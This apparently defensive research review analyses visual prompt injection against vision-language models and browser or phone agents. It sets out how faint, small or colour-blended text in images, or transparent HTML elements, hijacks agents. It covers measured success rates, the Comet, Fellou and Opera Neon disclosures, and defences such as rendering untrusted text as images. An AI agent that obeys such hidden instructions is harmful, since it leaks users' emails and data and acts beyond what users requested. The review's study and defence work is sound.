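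The often-quoted range from 10% to 64% overstates the effect of colour, because the wording also changed. The longer version, which added an instruction to disregard the objects in the photograph, raised success from 41% to 64% at the same colour, position and offset. That 23-point gain is about as large as the 22-point difference between one-colour and patch-coloured letters at +20.

Text in a single colour worked best on large, uniform regions, such as a pavement or a wall, where the background doesn't obscure the letters. If a letter is 20 units brighter than its surroundings, that difference is ten times the variation on a wall whose brightness varies by about 2 units, but only half the variation in foliage that varies by 40 units.

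Blending each pixel also preserves the texture inside the letters. A brick or a leaf continues through the stroke, slightly brighter, so the outline is hard to separate from the pattern. Filling the letters with one flat colour removes that texture and leaves a smooth shape, which may explain why the text still worked in 18% of cases at an offset of 0, when its colour was exactly the average of the region. In a perfectly uniform region, text at that offset would have been invisible to the model as well as to people.

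Large regions also help because they can fit a whole instruction at full size. Nagaraja and colleagues favoured large regions when placing the text, so their results don't separate the benefit of uniform colour from the benefit of space.

Plain areas may help people notice the text too. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests a different kind of image manipulation on web agents, reports that its changes can become noticeable on simple, light backgrounds. A busy background hides letters from people but also from the model, and nobody has measured which it affects more.

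Zhu also changed the pixels inside letters by a fixed amount, but a single copy succeeded 48.6% of the time at 16 units, compared with 10% for the blended text shown to GPT-4-turbo. Because the methods are similar, colour alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The tests used different models and pictures, and Zhu's model only had to pick one of four breeds, while GPT-4-turbo had to abandon describing the photograph altogether.

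### Small print

Shrinking the text can defeat an attack even when the text isn't colored to match its background. Nagaraja and colleagues shrank the eight wordings that had succeeded at least 90% of the time in bright purple. Success fell from an average of about 95% to 37.9% at a font scale of 0.30, 26.8% at 0.25, 10% at 0.20, 1% at 0.15 and zero at 0.10.

Font scale is a multiplier, not a height in pixels. In OpenCV, a common graphics library that uses such a scale, 0.30 gives capitals about 6 pixels tall and 0.20 gives about 4. The steep fall would then be close to the smallest size at which models can read clean print, but Nagaraja and colleagues don't name their software, so the conversion is a guess. They also sent only 100 requests for each wording and size, which would cover just 20 photographs if they sent each one five times, as they did elsewhere.

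In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested how font size affects more recent models. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on a white 1024 by 1024 pixel background, in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, and told each model to follow the instructions in the image. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with at some of those sizes, and when it received the same requests as ordinary typed text.

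| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 12 pixels | 7.0 | 18.8 | 75.5 | 42.7 |
| 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28 pixels | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

In 6-pixel type, GPT-4o and Claude complied with almost none of the requests, but Mistral still complied with 15% and Qwen with 24%, about half of Qwen's best rate. Beyond 10 or 12 pixels, larger type made little difference to any of the four models.

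A 6-pixel font has capitals only about 4 pixels tall, so the rise between 6 and 10 pixels matches the reading limits measured by Tang and Shin and by Vohra and Xu. Qwen's high rate at 6 pixels may not mean that it read whole requests. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted any information that could help someone with the harmful aim, so a model that made out only a few key words could still give an answer that counted.

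Other kinds of damage had uneven effects on 20-pixel text. Halving the contrast hardly changed the results, with Claude's rate going from 18.0% to 14.9% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 75.4%. Black letters on white are still easy for people to read at half contrast, so we can learn little from this about hidden text. Heavy blur reduced Claude's rate to 0.7% and Mistral's to 26.7%. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rates for Claude, Mistral and Qwen, but left GPT-4o's unchanged at about 6%.

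Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict success without attacking a model. They used embedding models, which turn both images and text into lists of numbers, and calculated the distance between the picture of a request (I) and its typed text (T):

d = ‖ I/‖I‖ − T/‖T‖ ‖

A small distance means that the embedding model treats the picture much like the words it contains. Across the twelve font sizes, smaller distances went with higher success, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.93. But success levelled off at 10 to 12 pixels, while the distance generally kept shrinking up to 28. The distance is therefore a rough guide to whether text is readable, but it doesn't reliably show whether making readable text larger will help.

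Resolution matters as well as font size. In tests on documents turned into images, Liu and colleagues planted a command for the model to replace its whole answer with a fixed phrase. The command's success rate rose by more than 25 percentage points when they enlarged the font from 20 to 32, and also when they kept the font setting fixed and widened the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. Resolution had a larger effect when the type was small.

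The lowest resolution also made the model worse at answering questions about documents with no planted command. It scored 42.2 out of 100, compared with 48.7 at the usual resolution.

### Newer models

The rendering tests in *Repeat-After-Me* cover three models from 2026 and come closer to a realistic attack. The user asked a question about a scanned document, and the injected text was meant to make the model call an unrelated tool. An attack counted as a success only if the model called the exact tool with the exact details the attacker wanted. In the table, "automatic" means the text was as large as would fit on one line. All figures are percentages.

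| Font size in pixels | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| 10 | 9 | 13 | 76 |
| 12 | 12 | 34 | 71 |
| 14 | 19 | 35 | 88 |
| 16 | 24 | 43 | 82 |
| 20 | 32 | 42 | 65 |
| 24 | 32 | 39 | 70 |
| Automatic | 47 | 47 | 85 |

Small type greatly reduced the success rate against Claude and GPT-5.5. The rate for GPT-5.5 was already close to its maximum at 16 pixels, while Claude's kept rising with type size. Gemini's results show no clear trend. Each percentage is based on 100 tasks, so chance alone can move it by almost 10 points either way, which could account for much of the variation in Gemini's column.

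The second test made the text progressively closer to the colour of the page, from 0 (black) to 238 (almost the page colour).

| Blend value | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| 102 | 40 | 40 | 77 |
| 128 | 26 | 30 | 82 |
| 178 | 0 | 13 | 82 |
| 200 | 0 | 7 | 82 |
| 238 | 0 | 0 | 77 |

The paper doesn't define the blend value precisely. If it is the grey level of letters on a white page, 178 corresponds to a Weber contrast of about 55%, which people can read easily. Claude's rate was already zero at 178. On that reading, an attacker would have failed against Claude long before the text became faint enough for people to miss. GPT-5.5 still followed the text at slightly higher values, but not at 238.

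On the same assumption, text at 238 has a Weber contrast of about 15%. A viewer could probably still read large letters at that contrast, but might easily overlook them. Gemini called the attacker's tool in 77% of cases, so making the text this faint reduced its effect very little. The test didn't include fainter text, so we don't know how much fainter it could have been and still worked.

Claude and GPT-5.5 may well have read the text at 178 without following it, since most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 could read much fainter text. A determined attacker might also do better than these results suggest by tuning the wording for small or pale text, since the wording tested appears to have been tuned at the default size and contrast.

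### Whether the user asked for something else

These success rates are hard to compare, mainly because the tests differed in what else the model was asked to do. In some, the user had asked for something other than what the hidden text said, and in others the model only had to respond to the image.

| Experiment | User's request | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Name the breed, from four options | The attacker's wrong breed |
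| Nagaraja and colleagues | None | The attacker's phrase |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Follow the instructions in the image | Any useful answer to a harmful request |
| *Repeat-After-Me* | Answer a question about a document | The exact tool call |

*Repeat-After-Me* criticises earlier work, including the study by Nagaraja and colleagues, for testing models without a user's task, which real agents usually have. GPT-4-turbo received photographs with no message, so any instruction in the picture was the only one it had. The attack's 64% success rate would probably have been lower if a user had asked a specific question. The comparison that included ATPI also made the attack easier, because its prompt asked the model to describe the text in the image.

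Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, measured the effect of competition directly. They wrote 21 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as replying in French and replying in German. They typed one instruction and put the other in an image as plainly visible text. They swapped which instruction was in the image and which came first, and made 420 requests to each of six models.

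All six models followed a single instruction almost every time, whether it was typed or in the image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in the image, the models followed the typed one more often, by 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6. A conflicting typed instruction can therefore remove nearly all of an image instruction's effect, even when that instruction isn't hidden.

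In the other experiments, the hidden instruction competed less directly with the user's request. Zhu's hidden text gave a wrong answer to the user's question, so the model could obey it and still appear to do its task. In *Repeat-After-Me*, the model could both call the tool and answer the question. An attack that forces the model to choose between the two requests would probably do worse.

The results also depend on how each experiment counted success. The font-size test counted compliance with harmful requests, which GPT-4o could read and still refuse, so its low rates don't mean that it had trouble reading large type. It complied with at most 7.7% of the requests in images and 35.6% of the same requests when typed, and it could refuse them as harmful in either format. A harmless instruction of the same size might have succeeded much more often.

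Models also differ in how readily they follow text in images, which helps to explain why Gemini was so insensitive to contrast. Zhang and colleagues tested seven fixed attack templates in documents rendered as ordinary black-on-white images. The attacks made Gemini 3.1 Pro call the attacker's tool in 55.4% of cases, but never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The 47% starting rate for these two models in *Repeat-After-Me* required wording tuned against each one.

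## When a hidden instruction fails, was it unread or disobeyed?

An attack can fail because the model couldn't read the hidden instruction or because it read the instruction but didn't follow it. A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Tests with plainly legible text show that models often read commands they don't follow. There is much less evidence about text that people would miss.

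The reason a hidden instruction failed matters when a newer model replaces the tested one. If the old model couldn't read the text, a successor with sharper vision could be vulnerable. Sharper vision alone shouldn't change much if the old model read the instruction but didn't follow it, though different training might.

An early experiment linked reading ability to vulnerability. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) printed commands above 500 photographs that told the model to drop the user's task and do a different one. The commands worked on GPT-4V in 15.8% of cases and on Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision in 6.6%, but in at most 1.8% on three open models. Success rose with accuracy on a separate reading test (correlation 0.861). This is weak evidence, because with only five models, a correlation that strong would arise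 by chance about 6% of the time if reading and obedience were unrelated. Reading a command also wasn't enough by itself, since GPT-4V could read the printed commands but obeyed typed ones more often.

A model can read a command and still fail to carry it out because it puts the user's request first, refuses a harmful command, or attempts the command but copies a detail wrongly.

### Turning untrusted text into pictures

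If models obey images less than typed text, a developer could protect them by turning untrusted text into images. Zhang and colleagues, who tested typed instructions against instructions in images, call this defence Pictionary. Software draws every outside document or tool output as black text on a white background before the model receives it. The user's request and the system's rules stay as typed text. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because developers teach models to follow instructions mainly through text, and to treat images as material to describe.

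They tested it on two benchmarks with seven fixed attack wordings. In DirectInject, the user asks questions about a document that contains a command to call an unrelated tool. In AgentDojo, the command appears in the output of a tool that an agent uses for a longer task, such as banking. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
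|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 22.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 | 7.1 | 50.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 41.5 |
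| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 46.4 | 90.0 | 49.2 |

Poor reading explains little of the drop. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to transcribe AgentDojo pages, every model got at least 97% of the words right. The models made more mistakes with long numbers, and a transfer attempted with a misread account number would count as a failed attack. But when the researchers also counted attempts with wrong or missing details as successes, the success rate with images rose by at most 6.2 percentage points.

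The protection is weaker against attackers who adapt. Zhang and colleagues pooled attacks from two automated search methods and from seven experts who spent 144 hours devising them. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, at least one of these attacks worked against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 97.8% of cases, even with images. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that rate fell from 97.6% with text to 9.5% with images. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had resisted every fixed attack in images, but the pooled attacks succeeded in 16.7% and 11.9% of cases, barely less than with text.

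Training can also weaken the protection. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions written as images. The success rate of attacks through images then rose by 13 to 19 points, although the training contained no attacks. They didn't repeat the training with typed instructions, so part of the rise may have occurred because the models became more likely to follow instructions of any kind. Still, a model that reads a hidden instruction but doesn't follow it today could start following such instructions after further training, for instance to operate computers from screenshots, even if its vision doesn't improve.

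The explanation that instruction training makes typed attacks succeed more often than image attacks is only partly convincing. In Qwen3.5-9B, this training raised the success rate of typed attacks from 2.4% to 69.0%, and that of image attacks only from zero to 4.8%, as the explanation predicts. But InternVL3.5-38B already had a large gap before that training, with success rates of 50.0% for typed attacks and 2.4% for image attacks.

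Pictionary doesn't help when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a screenshot or scan, so it doesn't cover low-visibility text in images.

### The same commands as text and as page images

Liu and colleagues compared commands planted in typed documents and in page images, and also examined why some of the commands fail. They used 191 documents, each with a question to answer, and three kinds of command. "Append" was an instruction to add a marker on a new line after the answer, "format" to put the marker and the answer on one line, separated by a vertical bar, and "replace" to give a fixed phrase instead of the answer. The system prompt instructed the models to treat the document as untrusted.

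The table gives the percentage of responses that carried out the command.

| Model | Append, text | Append, image | Format, text | Format, image | Replace, text | Replace, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 71.7 | 11.4 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 97.9 | 59.8 | 30.6 | 0.2 |
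| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 | 4.5 | 61.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 | 0.6 | 89.3 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

Putting append and format commands in images made them less successful on every model, but Qwen still carried out most replacement commands. Gemini followed about half of the append and format commands in images and almost none of the replacements. An average over the three commands would hide which ones each model is vulnerable to.

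The models could still read the pages as images. Their scores on the original questions with images were 93% to 102% of their scores with text. Among the 46 documents where Qwen answered perfectly in both forms, it followed the append command in 72.4% of text trials but only 3.4% of image trials. Qwen did have trouble with questions that required combining information from two separate passages, where its score with images was only 62% of its score with text.

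Legibility still mattered for some commands. Larger type or a wider page image raised Qwen's rate of following the replacement command by more than 25 percentage points, so some attacks with smaller type or a narrower image may have failed because Qwen couldn't read the command.

Placement and wording had even larger effects. Liu and colleagues tested 90 of the documents with the command on its own page and its wording tied to the user's question. Qwen then carried out the append command with an ordinary phrase in 51.1% of image trials and the format command in 73.9%. With the command inside the document, its rates on the same 90 documents had been zero and 2.2%. Both versions used the same default rendering, so poor vision probably didn't cause the earlier failures.

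An attacker can gain even more by trying several commands. When Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of eight commands worked, Qwen's append gap between text and images shrank from 37.4 points to 3.3. GPT-5-nano's gaps remained, so repeated attempts don't always remove the protection.

### Commands that models copied but did not follow

To separate reading a command from following it, Liu and colleagues gave three models three tasks on these 90 documents, again with the command inside the document. One task was to copy out the command without obeying it. Another was to identify the command's operation from four options and give the exact marker or phrase. The third was to answer the original question, which tested whether the model would carry out the command. The table gives the percentages for page images.

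| Model and command | Copied | Identified | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 66.9 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 72.0 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 75.6 | 48.9 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 51.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 54.4 | 55.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 36.6 | 85.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91.1 | 91.1 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 97.8 | 93.3 | 57.8 |
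| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 95.6 | 98.9 | 0.0 |

Poor reading can't explain every failure. Gemini copied nearly all the replacement commands but carried out none of them. GPT-5-nano copied about half of the append and format commands and also carried out none.

A low copying score doesn't prove that a model couldn't read the command either. When the replacement command was typed, Qwen copied only 1.1% of the commands because it obeyed 89 of the 90 instead. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to transcribe a task written in an image, describes the same failure as typical.

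Liu and colleagues also replaced the page images with automatic transcripts of them, errors included. Qwen followed the append and format commands 41.8% of the time when given the transcripts, compared with 1.1% for the images and 71.0% for the original text. Correcting the errors in the transcribed commands raised the rate by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Qwen could therefore follow a command despite transcription errors when it received the command as text.

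Another test left the pages unchanged and varied only what the user allowed. When the user permitted the operation in the document without restating it, Gemini carried out the append and format commands every time. Qwen also carried out commands in images much more often. Since the pages were the same, Gemini must have been able to read the commands it ignored when the user prohibited them. GPT-5-nano still did far worse with images than with text, so reading errors may account for some of its failures.

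Models can also ignore text they can read when planning physical tasks or image edits. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) overlaid white text on photographs and tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most detected the text over 80% of the time when asked to extract it, but many left it out of their plans. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful notices when planning. It seems to have ignored the text in general rather than recognising which instructions were hostile.

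A model that warns about an injection may not have identified the command. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, asked models to flag commands in web screenshots and mark their locations with boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout were almost equally good at ranking screenshots by risk, but Qwen both flagged and correctly located 42.6% of the attacks, and Llama only 4.7%. Some models quote the right words but draw the box in the wrong place, so a misplaced box doesn't prove that the model misread the text.

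### Where the command is inside the model

A language model uses attention to draw on other parts of its input as it processes each token. Liu and colleagues used Qwen's open weights to trace how a command influences the answer. They blocked the rest of the input, and the answer, from attending to the tokens at the command's position.

With typed text, this reduced success from 90.6% to zero for the append command and from 83.3% to zero for the format command. With images, success fell only from 53.1% to 46.9% for the append command and from 79.2% to 76.0% for the format command. Blocking the whole page that contained the command reduced success to zero for both commands.

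The difference arises because the vision encoder shares information between patches before the language model receives them, so tokens from blank or unrelated parts of the page can also carry the command. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the command's own tokens blocked and replaced the page's other tokens with those from a page whose command named a different code. Qwen's answers then matched the ones it gave for that other page, including the code.

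Using only Qwen's internal values at the position of an image command, a simple classifier could also identify which of two codes the command named, with 98.4% accuracy. Qwen carried out these commands less often than that, so it often encoded which code was named without acting on it.

A defender who deletes the image tokens covering a suspicious line may therefore not remove the instruction, at least in Qwen3-VL-8B. Erasing the line from the pixels before encoding the image would be safer.

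### Tiny text and harmful requests

Models often fail to follow instructions in very small type because they can't read them. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) examined 50 harmful requests in a 6-pixel font. GPT-4o complied with none of them. It reported that it couldn't read the text in 35 cases and refused in 10.

The researchers then altered the images to make the text easier for models to read. GPT-4o's reports of unreadable text fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and it complied only once. Mistral-Large-3's misread requests fell from 23 to 11, and its compliance rose from 44% to 58%. When the text was harder to read, GPT-4o had missed requests it would otherwise have refused, while Mistral had missed some harmful requests it would otherwise have carried out.

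The counts don't perfectly separate reading from refusal. The alteration may have affected refusals directly, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer requests in rotated text after the same alteration. Balakrishnan and Mendapara also chose requests that GPT-4o and Claude had complied with when they were typed but not when they were shown as degraded images, so the 50 cases aren't representative.

### What carries over to faint text

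Liu and colleagues used ordinary page type that people could read, and so did Zhang and colleagues. Their results show that a failed attack doesn't prove the model couldn't read the command. We can't use these results to estimate how often models fail to read fainter text, because faintness adds a difficulty that the tests didn't include.

A simple formula separates the two steps:

S = R × F

The attack success rate, S, is the share of commands the model reads, R, multiplied by the share of those it then follows, F. If we treat copying as a measure of reading, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an R of 91.1% and an S of 37.8% for the append command, so F was about 41%. Text faint enough to halve R would then reduce S to about 19%, if F stayed the same. GPT-5-nano had an F of zero for that command, so it would fail at every contrast, and testing it with faint text would not show how well it sees.

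A model may treat faint text differently even when it can read it, so F may not stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the same legible words on a mock search page, instead of a plain white one, lowered attack success by 6 to 8 points on three models. The drop in *Repeat-After-Me* from 47% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could therefore come from worse reading, less willingness to follow faint text, or both, and the published success rates can't show which.

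Asking the models to transcribe the same pale text would help show whether they read it, but would not settle the question. The request makes a model look for words it might otherwise overlook, so the transcript can overstate how much the model reads during an attack. The transcript can also understate it. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) points out that partly recovered text may influence a model's action even if the model never states the full text.

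## What happens when browser and computer-use agents meet faint text?

Faint text can hijack an agent that reads a page as an image. In October 2025 the browser company Brave demonstrated this on Perplexity's Comet browser, where nearly invisible words in an image made the assistant reveal the user's email address. There is little evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because most tests of agents used either plainly visible text or text hidden in a page's code.

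A browser agent is a model connected to software that lets it open web pages, click and type. A computer-use agent can also run programs and change files on the user's machine.

### Two ways to read a page

An agent can read a web page from a screenshot or from text that software extracts from the page's HTML (the code that describes its contents and layout). The two methods expose the agent to different kinds of hidden text.

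| How the text is hidden | Agent reading the text layer | Agent reading a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Pale letters in ordinary page text | Exposed | Exposed if the model can read them |
| Pale letters inside a picture | Not exposed | Exposed if the model can read them |
| Letters in exactly the background colour | Exposed | Not exposed |
| A fully transparent page element | Exposed | Not exposed |
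| Type one pixel tall | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Comments in the page's code | Exposed if the software keeps them | Not exposed |

"Exposed" means that the method itself doesn't protect the agent, although software can filter some hidden elements out of the text layer. Many agents combine the two methods and are exposed to both kinds of text.

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested both routes on SeeAct, a research agent that works in two stages. The model first describes its next step using only a screenshot, then also receives the HTML and picks the page element to act on. The test covered 177 steps involving personal data, such as a name or an email address, on saved copies of real websites. Liao and colleagues added an element to each page with an instruction to type that data into it.

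When the element was fully transparent, GPT-4V typed the personal detail into it in up to 70% of steps. That was the highest rate among 24 combinations of design and position, and the averages for the three designs ranged from 38% to 45%. The agent usually continued its task normally afterwards, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything.

Fully transparent elements never succeeded in stealing the user's whole request, as opposed to a single detail. SeeAct decides what to type in its first stage, and the screenshot it uses there didn't show the attacker's instruction. When Liao and colleagues raised the opacity to 20%, the instruction appeared in the screenshot and GPT-4V leaked the full request in up to 16% of steps, though two LLaVA models still never leaked it.

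The 16% result comes from text that people can see. Black letters at 20% opacity on a white page come out at about RGB 204, a Weber contrast of about 40%, and people can read them easily if they look. Liao and colleagues describe the elements as slightly visible. *MIRAGE* classes the text in this attack as highly conspicuous, although it is promoting a rival method.

### Why a signed-in agent raises the stakes

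A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction usually gives a bad answer, but an agent in a signed-in browser can open the user's email, bank or work accounts and act there as the user.

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent can defeat this protection without breaking any rule, because it has legitimate access to both sites. It can read a message in the user's mailbox, then open an address on the attacker's website that includes the message's contents. The attacker's server records the address and so receives the data.

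Perplexity had evidence of this risk before it released its Comet browser in July 2025. It had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser, and the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. In August 2025, Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* reported a related flaw. When a user asked Comet to summarize a page, it passed part of the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request, so an instruction on the page could make Comet access the user's emails in another tab.

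### The Comet screenshot attack

The October flaw could be exploited through text in an image instead of page text. Comet lets a user take a screenshot of a website and ask its assistant about it. Brave hid instructions in an image as faint, light blue letters on a yellow background.

Willison reproduces the demonstration, in which the page showed a yellow wall with wooden shutters and the user asked who the author was. Comet extracted the hidden words from the screenshot and passed them to its model without distinguishing them from the user's question. The assistant followed them as though the user had typed them. The instructions were to find the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, then visit an outside website with that address in the link.

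The attack required the user to take the screenshot, so loading the page was not enough. But the user's question was ordinary and didn't ask the model to look for hidden text, as Goodside's question to GPT-4V had done in 2023.

Blue text on a yellow background may have helped hide the words. Blue accounts for only about 7% of luminance in the W3C formula, so a large change in a colour's blue value can leave its brightness almost the same. The model receives the full change in the blue value. A person could still notice the difference in colour, especially in large letters, and Brave did not report testing whether viewers could see the text.

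Brave suspected that Comet used separate text-recognition software to extract the words, but couldn't check because Comet's code is not public. If so, the model received the instruction as text. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B followed some commands far more often when given automatic transcripts than when given page images. Adding text recognition to an agent could therefore make it more vulnerable, even if the model's own vision stayed the same.

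Brave discovered the screenshot flaw and reported it to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, gave notice of public disclosure the next day, and published the details on October 21. Willison said at the time that it was unclear from Brave's post whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw. Perplexity's head of communications had said that a flaw reported by Brave was fixed, but was referring to the one from August. On October 22, according to PPC Land, Perplexity's security team acknowledged in a blog post that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry".

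### Fellou and Opera Neon

Brave published two other browser attacks in the same month, and neither used faint text in an image.

The Fellou attack used visible text, and Brave found that the browser had some resistance to hidden instructions, so it is a poor example of the danger of concealment. The user only had to tell the browser to go to a page, because Fellou sent the page's content to its model without waiting for a request to summarise it. In the demonstration, text on the page led the agent to open Gmail, read the title of the latest email and send that title to the attacker's site. Brave reported the flaw on August 20 and disclosed it together with the Comet flaw.

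In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib describe putting an instruction in a fully transparent HTML element. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Opera Neon processed all the page's HTML, including that element. The agent then went to the user's Opera account page, found their email address and sent it to the attacker's server. A screenshot of the page would not have contained the instruction.

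| Browser | Where the instruction was | How the assistant received it | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Faint letters in an image | Screenshot | Took a screenshot and asked about it |
| Fellou | Visible page text | Page content | Asked the browser to open the page |
| Opera Neon | Transparent HTML element | HTML | Asked for a summary |

Opera Neon also has the clearest evidence of a fix. Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on October 14, but Opera's bug-reporting system rejected the report because it lacked written steps to reproduce the attack. Opera found the report during a manual check on October 20 and released a fix that evening. Brave's researchers confirmed a few hours later that their attack no longer worked.

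Opera rated the risk as low partly because it could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time. A recording of one successful attack doesn't show how often the attack works. But a 10% success rate is still serious if an attacker can bring thousands of people to a page. Opera's stronger reason was that the user had to visit a particular page and then give a command that triggered the instruction.

### Agents and visible text

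Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, tested agents on 306 imitation web pages with instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. Cao and colleagues say a person would usually spot these visible instructions, but they assumed the user had left the agent unsupervised. The attacks aimed to make agents send private files, delete data or take other actions the user hadn't requested.

Anthropic's computer-use software relied on screenshots. The other tool, the open-source Browser Use, also gave agents access to the page's HTML, which contained the same instructions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

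| Software and model | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Browser Use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
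| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| Browser Use, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
| Browser Use, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

The high rates for Browser Use are weak evidence of how well agents read text in images. DeepSeek-V3 accepts only text, yet it completed most of the attacks on four of the five platforms, so it must have received the instructions through the HTML. The two rows for computer use are better evidence about screenshots, with rates from 0% to 51% for text the agents had no trouble reading. Making the same text fainter would probably lower those rates.

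Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates for computer use partly to Anthropic's training and an additional layer of protection. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those defences, because the two kinds of software read pages differently and had different tasks, with 219 cases for computer use and 87 for Browser Use. On Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with Anthropic's protections than without them.

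An agent was also more likely to attempt an attacker's task that resembled the user's. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, compared with 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Many of the malicious tasks involved sending something, as replying does. Comet's user had only asked about an author, so that attack succeeded without such a resemblance.

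Warning the agents in their system prompt had no consistent effect. It lowered success for some combinations of model and website and raised it for others. Liao and colleagues likewise found that a warning barely changed the results of their attack on SeeAct.

### Faint text on phone screens

A test on phones provides better evidence that agents' models can read faint text. For *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote an Android app that overlaid the whole screen with nearly transparent text. The phone agents in the study send screenshots to a model, so the overlay appeared in every image the model received.

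The researchers showed the models a harmless six-word phrase at five opacities from 2% to 20%, with 20 trials each. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V extracted it every time. Qwen3-VL-Plus missed it once, at 2%. AutoGLM-Phone, a 9-billion-parameter model, missed it twice at 2% and once at 5%.

If the letters were black on white, 2% opacity corresponds to RGB 250, the same off-white that Cheng and colleagues used. The result therefore extends their finding to newer models and to text over a real phone screen. It also makes poor vision an unlikely explanation for why Claude Opus 4.7 stopped following paler instructions in *Repeat-After-Me*. Those instructions were probably still much darker than RGB 250 when it stopped, and Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, could read much fainter text. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests used different images and may have used different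 letter sizes.

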